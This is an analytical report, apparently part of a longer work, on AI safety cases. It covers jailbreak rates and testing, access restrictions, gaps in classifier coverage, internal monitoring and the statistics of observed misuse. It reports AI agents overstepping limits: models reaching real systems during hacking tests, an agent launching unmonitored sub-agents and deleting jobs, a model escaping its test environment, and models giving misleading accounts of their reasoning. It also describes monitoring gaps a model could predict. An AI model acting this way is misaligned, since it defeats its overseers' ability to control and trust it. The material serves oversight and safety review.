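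Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that a single answer could make a large difference if an attacker is stuck on only one or a few problems. By August, Anthropic was arguing that the models' poor strategic judgement limited what anyone could get from one interaction. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes the attacker lacks strategy, when they may instead lack a specific fact or technique.

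How much occasional jailbreaks help an attacker depends on whether the attacker needs steady guidance or a single session. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. At one day in ten, a 60-day project would have help on about six scattered days, which would be of little use to an attacker who needs steady guidance. But if one session is enough and each day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one suitable day is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or about 99.8 per cent, and at one day in five it is practically certain.

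Days with a working jailbreak tend to cluster, because a jailbreak works until somebody fixes the vulnerability. The table compares scattered days with 30-day spells separated by random gaps that average 270 days. In both cases, a jailbreak works on an average of one day in ten.

| When the jailbreak works | At least one day of help in 60 | At least 14 days of help in 60 | Chance of six months with no jailbreak |
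|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered single days | 99.8% | 0.2% | Less than one in 100 million |
| 30-day spells | 28% | 20% | 46% |

When spells last a month, far fewer projects get any help. But the chance of at least two weeks of help, the kind that worries Anthropic most, is about a hundred times higher. Slow repairs could therefore undermine the argument even if its first step is right.

The last column concerns Anthropic's clean record. In February, the company knew of no highly effective public jailbreak in more than six months. If such jailbreaks lasted less than a day each, that record would show that one was available on far fewer than one day in ten. But if each lasted a month, a developer with a jailbreak available one day in ten on average would still have a clean six months almost half the time. The record is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long jailbreaks take to fix.

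GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network took little more than five hours. A developer can't rely on fixing a gap in its safeguards during a hacking attack that short, so the safeguards have to stop the first serious request. That is a good reason for a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, even though such a margin blocks legitimate work.

### What independent testers have found

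The best comparison across developers comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested models against widely accessible kinds of jailbreak in four areas of weapons development and in hacking. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random and another 500 with expert guidance, and called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area. The table shows their counts beside two results from the UK institute, taken from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

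| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | Universal jailbreak within six hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, for longer agent tasks within days |

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak differs widely between developers. Finding one at random cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues could give only a minimum cost for the models where they found none, and the true cost might be far higher. An attacker blocked by one developer can therefore try another developer's model.

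The last two rows show how much a finding of no successful attacks depends on how testers search. The UK institute needed at most six hours to break GPT-5.5, on which 1,500 prepared attacks failed. The institute tested the model in April, three months before Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI published their results, so OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerability by then. But the FAR.AI team also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target model, which are among the most powerful. The team presents its test as a minimum standard, so a model that fails is poorly protected, but one that passes may still be insecure.

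Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often a single attempt to get help with a biological or chemical weapon succeeds. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4, 2.3 and 5.7 per cent respectively.

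These rates are low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts were independent, that chance would reach 50 per cent after 24 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 against Gemini 4 Neon. One success is not a universal jailbreak, however, which would spare the attacker most further attempts. Without one, a person who needed 50 separate answers at 2.9 per cent each would have to make about 1,700 attempts, nearly all of them failures that could lead to a ban. A low success rate therefore protects against long projects mainly when the developer also acts on repeated failures.

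Gray Swan also runs public contests. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. That supports the idea that safeguards stop most casual users, but the risk comes from the few who persist and anyone they share their methods with.

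### What a failed search shows

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in its latest defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, according to CNAS. The rule for counting failures in capability tests also applies to hours of searching. If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,700 hours without one means, with 95 per cent confidence, that they find fewer than one every 570 hours or so. A crowd the size of Gray Swan's contest would put in 570 hours if each person spent eight minutes. The crowd is probably less skilled on average than the testers, but people spend a great deal of time searching for jailbreaks in a popular product.

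The bound also holds only for people who search in the same way. By February, the UK institute had developed a more powerful search method. Mowshowitz notes that by August the institute was finding new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible.

How long testers take to find a jailbreak also depends on their access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that government testers could see the classifiers' scores and had information about the system that helped them choose where to look. Outsiders have neither, so a jailbreak that takes such testers a few hours might take an attacker much longer. A safety case should state how long its testers had, what they knew and which methods they used, because the number of hours means little without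 the other details.

A developer can use two teams working separately to estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team finds 10 and the second finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second team found 40 per cent of the first team's jailbreaks, so a rough guess is that it found 40 per cent of all jailbreaks. That puts the total at about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy ones, but it is more informative than two statements that testing was extensive.

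Much of the February evidence is now out of date for a different reason. On 19 October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in the company's biology classifiers. Anthropic compared it with bounties run between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

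The bounty was the main evidence that universal jailbreaks are rare, but there is now a better way to search for them. A reviewer should therefore no longer accept a clean bounty record as showing that few remain to be found. The new search also helps the developer, which can use it to test every new classifier within two days of building it. Attackers with enough money and skill may build similar tools, though without Anthropic's access to its own systems. Anthropic says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

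A developer also has to decide in advance which discoveries would count as a failure. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reported a jailbreak to US officials. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious it was. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and not universal, while the government considered it serious enough to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic then withdrew the model from public use, according to CNAS.

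After restoring access, Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score combines how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to obtain. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

The scale lets a developer make specific commitments, such as withdrawing access at level 3 until the repair is complete. But it measures marginal risk, because it compares a jailbreak with the tools that attackers already have. The same jailbreak therefore scores lower once other companies' models can do as much. A developer that promises low absolute risk in its safety case would also need to score each jailbreak against a fixed baseline.

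## Restricting access and checking that the restrictions hold

If determined attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards, it helps to keep most of them away from the model. Developers do this with deployment restrictions, which limit who may use a model, through which product and for what. A developer who argues from limited access accepts that the model could cause serious harm, but claims that nobody who would use it that way can reach it. The developer therefore has to identify everyone who can get an answer from the model, including its own staff and contractors, and know which safeguards apply to each of them.

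### Vetted users and staged release

Vetting relies on the developer recognising dangerous applicants and on approved users not sharing their access. A staged release starts with a small group and widens later, so it also relies on the early users exposing problems, or doing enough protective work, before the model or a rival's equivalent reaches everyone else.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to organisations that secure critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got a model of this class only in June, when the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Giving the model to defenders and waiting for better safeguards fits a concern about hacking more closely than The Next Web's explanation, which links the decision to an episode in which the model escaped its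 test environment and emailed a researcher. A high risk rating was not the reason either, since Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an April update on the model's alignment.

The plan works only if defenders use their head start to fix flaws. Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web, but a known flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. A reviewer should ask how many flaws the software's maintainers had fixed by the time a comparable model became widely available.

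Vetting fails if someone who isn't on the list uses the model, as happened with Mythos Preview. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had gained unauthorized access. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the contractors were working on biological weapons, and would worry far more that they were collecting answers to train a copy of the model.

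### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

The same platforms also had a much larger gap. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses this data in training. The biology classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

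A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, and without logging the traffic never reached any review system. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that would stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

The Next Web reports when the gap ended but not how Anthropic found it. The tip about the other breach arrived in the same month and concerned the same platforms, so one investigation may have led to the other, though neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz says so. Routine monitoring probably didn't find the gap, because it received none of the traffic.

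Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and about 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. This result depends on how well the flagging worked.

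Anthropic acknowledged that before April an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker would have been hardest to spot in that role, because red-teamers can ask about weapons all day without seeming out of place. Yet red-teaming transcripts got the least review, with staff reading only about one in twelve of those that were flagged.

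Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its risk rating for February, when the gap was open, from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The review is reassuring about the harm done through this gap, but the gap's size and the eleven months it stayed open make it more likely that there are others.

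Outsiders have had little opportunity to look for channels that Anthropic has overlooked. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports but did not request one for the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed a different part of that report and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of it. A reviewer with only that document can question the company's reasoning but cannot discover a channel the company missed.

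### Strength and coverage

The bounty programme ran throughout those eleven months, but its testers could not have found the gap, because their conversations went through the classifiers. Their results measured how often a protected conversation yields something dangerous, but not how many conversations were protected.

If u is the share of attackers who can reach the model by an unprotected route, and b is the share of the others who get past the safeguards, then:

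share of attackers who get help = u + (1 − u) × b

In the invented power-grid example, 2 per cent of the 50 attackers who used the model got past the safeguards, which added 0.03 successful attacks a year. If one of the 50 got a job with a vendor whose traffic skips the safeguards, the figure would almost double, to 0.059. Even perfect classifiers would then only bring it back to 0.03, because they would not stop the attacker at the vendor.

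The share u is a share of attackers, not of traffic, so a channel that carries one conversation in a thousand can matter a great deal if attackers know about it and can get in. Mowshowitz remarks that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had gone around them.

Testing whether classifiers cover all traffic is simpler than testing how strong they are. A developer can compare the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers processed. The contractor traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a daily comparison should have shown a large, persistent gap. The developer can also send a harmless test request through every channel, designed to trigger the classifiers, and check that they block it and that an alert arrives.

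Anthropic could review the contractor traffic afterwards only because the raw transcripts still existed. Some business customers require the company to store none of their data, so it would have no transcripts to review after a gap affecting them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines this zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. For these customers, the monitoring has to work as the traffic comes in, because nobody can rerun it later.

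### Exemptions

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Vaccine researchers and security staff need answers that the classifiers block, so developers exempt some users. Anthropic's exemptions reportedly cover up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company, as well as government users with security clearance.

An exemption replaces the classifiers with trust in whoever did the vetting, such as an employer or a government, so the developer needs to know what that vetting involved. Exempting more people weakens the safety argument, even when the vetting is good. If one person in 100,000 would misuse the model, a group of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If thieves take over one account in a thousand each year, they gain ten accounts without classifiers a year from a group of that size.

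Exempting users also changes the threat model. Most of the February argument about known biological weapons concerned non-experts, who need months of guidance. An insider at a life sciences company may already have the practical skills and equipment that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked, so a few answers could be enough. The safety case for exempt users therefore needs its own estimate of how much the model raises the chance of success, and monitoring that still runs when the blocking is off.

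Hacking raises the same issue. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited partners and runs without cyber safeguards. An outsider therefore needs only an approved account to use the model without those safeguards. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The company was still developing companion rules for Mythos 5 partners, who already had access.

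### Internal use

When a company keeps a model internal, outsiders can't misuse it unless they steal it. The safety argument then depends on the assumptions that employees won't misuse the model, that the model won't cause serious harm on its own, and that monitoring covers enough of its use to catch either.

In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It did not give danger as the reason for withholding the model, though Mowshowitz speculates that the model might be too specialised or too dangerous to release.

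Employees use Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic tested it on research problems that its staff had already solved, and it identified the cause of 62.8 per cent of them, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a public release. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

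Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before employees could use it widely, and released it within the company in stages, beginning with a limited deployment in places with better controls. But the review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. In reviews this early, most or all of the test evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

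Internal monitoring as of July was uneven. For most employees, one monitor covered all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Another covered 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. Other internal traffic that involved tools was sampled at 0.2 per cent. If sampling is random, the sample is more likely than not to include at least one harmful action once a model has taken 3 of them at the 25 per cent rate, or 347 at the 0.2 per cent rate.

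Even then, the monitor has to flag the action as harmful, and the alert has to reach a person. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts. Staff read around 50 cases a week. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. By the end of August, the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

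One incident shows the risk of uneven coverage. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions allowed the agent to start other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. A harmful action that didn't disrupt anyone's work might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

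There are no public figures on how often internally deployed models act outside their authorised containers. In September the US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times this had happened in the past year. A safety case for internal use should include that number, along with the share of use in which someone would have noticed such an incident.

### Tests with the safeguards off

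Developers run uplift trials and hacking tests with the safeguards off, so during a test the argument that the model is safe because access is limited depends entirely on the test environment.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Separately, during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

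Anthropic found its three incidents only after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its monitoring programme mostly did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The company paused its hacking tests. It now asks outside testers to isolate the model from the internet by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under supervision, state in the prompt what it may not touch, and monitor its actions as they happen. Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

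Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, argue that the problem is wider than testing. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said at a briefing that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one.

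The documented cases support a narrower claim. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. But this happened during a test, as did Anthropic's cases, and neither company has said that its employees routinely work without any safeguards. There is better support for Chan's other point, that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which the model has been used. A published test of a protected product provides little evidence about an unprotected copy that has been running inside the company for months.

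### Models that staff consider unsafe to release

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the case for keeping models internal. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The most advanced models had been hard to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

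Some people wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies, perhaps giving outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some people feared that the companies would decide based on profit.

The sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models are. Whatever the results show, the proposal to keep the models internal protects against malicious customers but not against a model that acts without authorisation. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a model kept internal may still write the company's code and run on its computing clusters.

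Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company said in these statements what would make it stop using a model internally, and a reviewer should ask. Internal-only use also makes independent checking harder, because outside testers can examine an unreleased model only if the company invites them.

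### Protecting the weights

All of these restrictions depend on nobody copying the model, because they can't constrain someone who has stolen the weights. Theft may be hard to detect because the original stays in place. The warning signs are indirect, such as unusual outbound traffic or an unexplained login to a system that stores the weights.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April because it considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. These measures make theft more difficult and easier to detect. But according to Mowshowitz, the company's August report still described security at the ASL-3 level, which doesn't cover attacks by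 nation states. The argument about weight theft therefore doesn't apply to the attackers with the most resources.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a distillation attack, the rival collects large numbers of the model's answers, often through networks of fraudulent accounts, and trains its own model on them. The new model may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company Zhipu copied the hacking abilities of leading US models in this way. Only one of the misuse cases described in Anthropic's September threat report involved its strongest class of models, and that case was a distillation attack.

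Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic counts a campaign as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and noticeably improves the copy's performance in high-risk areas. Gathering 10,000 transcripts would now take the effort that once produced a million if the cut is 99 per cent, or 100,000 if it is 90 per cent, which a large company may be able to manage. The estimate may also exclude campaigns that Anthropic hasn't detected.

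### A coverage checklist

A developer can use these steps to check whether its restrictions and safeguards apply everywhere they should, and a reviewer can ask for the record of each step.

1. List every route by which anyone can get an answer from the model. Include contractors, outside testers, resellers, internal tools and old test systems.
2. For each route, record which safeguards run and who can switch them off. Make sure that switching off the blocking does not also switch off the logging.
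3. Compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number each safeguard processed, and explain any difference.
4. Send a harmless trigger request through every route after each change of configuration, and confirm that the safeguards block it and that someone receives the alert.
5. Give each exemption an owner, a maximum number of users and an expiry date. Record who vetted the users and which attackers that vetting could stop.
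6. Where a vendor does the vetting, have a tester apply for a job there under a false identity, with the agreement of the vendor's management.
7. State the sampling rate for every kind of internal use, and keep some random monitoring even where harm seems impossible.
8. Compare the attackers that weight security is designed to stop with those who would gain most from the model.
9. Record how each past failure came to light. An outside tip revealed the contractors' unauthorised access, deleted jobs revealed the unmonitored agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to its testing incidents. If routine checks rarely find the failures, assume that more remain and raise the risk estimate accordingly.

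## Reading the absence of observed misuse

Anthropic searched eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic, found no clearly concerning misuse, and was somewhat reassured. Developers and reviewers make a similar argument about released models. They argue that if people have used a model for months and nobody has reported a catastrophe, it is probably safer than its test scores suggest. Tests before release can't supply this kind of evidence, because it comes from real users with their own tools and aims.

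How much the absence of observed misuse proves depends on exposure, meaning how much the relevant people have used the model in ways that could have led to harm, and whether enough time has passed for that harm to occur. It also depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm and traced it to the model. If a dangerous model would probably also have shown no observed misuse, the absence is only weak evidence that the model is harmless.

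### Two quiet years

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, where the harm is a rare mass-casualty attack. All the numbers here are invented. If the model is dangerous, the reviewer expects people to use it in 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If it is harmless, the reviewer expects 0.01 a year, because someone may still use it in an attack that would have succeeded anyway.

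When attacks occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−r). That is 95.1 per cent for the dangerous model and 99.0 per cent for the harmless one. After a quiet year, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the model is dangerous = (0.2 × 0.951) / (0.2 × 0.951 + 0.8 × 0.990) = 19.4 per cent

The year has taught the reviewer almost nothing. A single attack, by contrast, would have raised the figure to about 55 per cent.

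Now suppose the harm is a common one, such as break-ins at small companies. The reviewer expects 10 a year if the model is dangerous and 2 if it isn't, and investigators detect 30 per cent of them and trace them to the model. They would find an average of 3 a year if the model is dangerous and 0.6 if it isn't. The chance of finding none in a year is 5.0 per cent if the model is dangerous and 54.9 per cent if it isn't, so finding none lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

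The result depends on how many more incidents people would have observed if the model were dangerous than if it weren't. That difference is 0.04 a year for the mass-casualty attack and 2.4 a year for the break-ins, and the odds of danger shrink by a factor of e raised to the difference. It would take 60 years with no observed attack to lower the odds as much as one year with no observed break-ins. A developer therefore can't use an excellent record on fraud or petty hacking to support a claim about weapons.

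Even for the common harm, the evidence weakens quickly if the assumptions change.

| Change to the break-in example | Chance that the model is dangerous after a quiet first year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| The developer discloses only half of the incidents it finds | 7.0% |
| Each attack takes nine months to prepare | 12.1% |
| Investigators find 3 per cent of incidents instead of 30 | 16.4% |
| All three | 19.5% |

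With all three changes, a year with no observed cases of a harm that might occur ten times a year provides about as much evidence as a year with no observed cases of one that might occur once every 20 years.

### Three hundred years

A developer might prefer to claim that the rate of some harm is below a fixed limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the harm occurs less than 0.01 times a year, the developer would need about 300 years of comparable exposure without an event, since −ln(0.05)/0.01 is 299.6. One year without an event, even with perfect detection, excludes only rates above 3 a year.

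The limit of 0.01 applies to the whole world's use of the model, so counting user-years doesn't show that a model meets it. By that count, a popular model with hundreds of millions of users would meet the requirement within minutes. Extra users add exposure only if they include more of the people who would attempt the harm, and a million more students asking for help with essays probably include very few.

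Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft software. Civil aviation commonly required that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated that a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for an average of more than a million years before it failed once, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

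Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability and sees it run for some time without failing should give only even odds that it will run that long again. By the same reasoning, three months without observed misuse would justify only even odds of three more. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. In one of their examples, someone who wants to use a thousand hours of testing to show that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing essentially has to believe this before testing begins.

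In a safety case, a short record without observed misuse therefore cannot make up for a weak argument about safeguards, though it adds a little support to an argument that is already strong.

A good record with earlier products also helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer has released eight models without a catastrophe, the chance that the ninth also avoids one is therefore only 90 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but a developer usually releases a new model because it can do things its predecessors couldn't.

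Repairing faults as they appear isn't enough either. The faults that cause errors most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintained that their message still held. They objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect. For example, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the simulation was faithful and would detect failures. They also thought it legitimate to accept a less demanding requirement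 early in a system's life, provided people treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

### "Proven in use"

Some industrial standards let a company rely on a component's service history. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls such a component "proven in use". Its least demanding safety level requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of continuous operation. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 34 years of failure-free operation on one machine. The most demanding level is a thousand times stricter.

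*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, sets two conditions besides long running time: the operator must have detected every failure, and future conditions must have exactly the same statistical properties as past ones. The message gave the resulting confidence as 90 per cent, but the software safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2013) later accepted that it should be 95. Ladkin's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2016) calls for detailed logs that cover all the relevant conditions, and warns about failures hidden by something else in the system.

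Companies have used this argument to claim more than these conditions allow. Andy Loebl (2013) describes reviewing one such claim for the US nuclear regulator in a message headed *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors because the software had run for four or five decades without failing. Fifty years without failure on a single installation would support a claim of less than 0.06 failures a year, or one every 17 years. More installations would support a lower rate if they ran the same version in similar conditions and somebody was recording failures.

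The standard's guidance may encourage such claims. In a paper also called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) found the standard's statistical annex "sparse and sometimes misleading" and set out to replace it.

An AI model meets neither of the mailing-list conditions. Developers don't detect every misuse, and the users, the tools around the model and often the safeguards change from month to month. A temperature sensor's past failures are also a fair sample of its future ones because nobody is trying to make it fail, whereas a person planning to misuse a model looks for the conditions in which its safeguards will fail.

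### Who was looking, and how

METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk from automated research, partly because months of public use had produced no credible report of such automation. This is fairly good evidence against full automation. Thousands of companies and laboratories were trying to get as much research as they could out of the model, and one that succeeded would have had reasons to advertise it. The harm also didn't depend on criminal intent, so ordinary use could have revealed the capability.

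The absence of public reports is weaker evidence about partial automation, especially inside companies that prefer to keep quiet. When METR noted that absence, the acceleration it later measured at Anthropic was already under way. Outsiders learned the size of that acceleration only in November 2026.

METR had used the same kind of evidence in March to assess a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of an organisation using it. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident that this risk was very low without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. The lack of incidents is weaker evidence here, because successful sabotage would be hidden by design and a flaw planted in a program might do no damage for years. It is still evidence against cruder misbehaviour, which a user would have seen.

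Anthropic said that it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its biology classifiers. A public jailbreak is much easier to look for than misuse. If outsiders could find one with an ordinary internet search, Anthropic could too, so the fact that it found none is strong evidence that none was publicly available.

Its search of private forums and black markets is harder to assess, because the outside firms it hired might have missed the ones where misuse occurs. A developer could test the firms' coverage by having a separate team place decoy offers in such forums and counting how many the firms report. Without a check like this, nobody can say how likely the firms were to find misuse if it existed.

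Staff reviewed a random 30 of the roughly 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts in the contractor traffic and found nothing clearly concerning. At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Anthropic could also have mixed transcripts of known misuse into the traffic to see how many its screening model missed.

The search was likely to find no misuse even if a small share of people would misuse the models. If one person in 100,000 would seek help with a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such person. The search is therefore poor evidence that another group of 50,000 people could safely use the same models without filters.

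### What people did observe

Developers can no longer say that they have seen no misuse of AI for hacking. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group with apparent links to Russian state espionage that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Criminals suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of compromising login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

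One of these criminals used an access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks. The developer would see such traffic coming from a paying customer's account. An investigator who traced the attacks to the account holder would at first have found the victim whose key was stolen.

The report also contains five biological cases, which Anthropic believes are the first such cases any company has published. The researchers worked on viruses or toxins in ways that could serve medicine or weapons, and all of them evaded the company's limits on where people may use its models. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* overstated the findings by reporting that the researchers had used the models to develop such weapons.

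The cases are more useful for judging exposure and detection:

- In one, the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists through a service that stored no conversations, and that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
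- In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers on stronger models confined this person to two weak ones, which helped mostly with clerical work, data analysis and study design.
- In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
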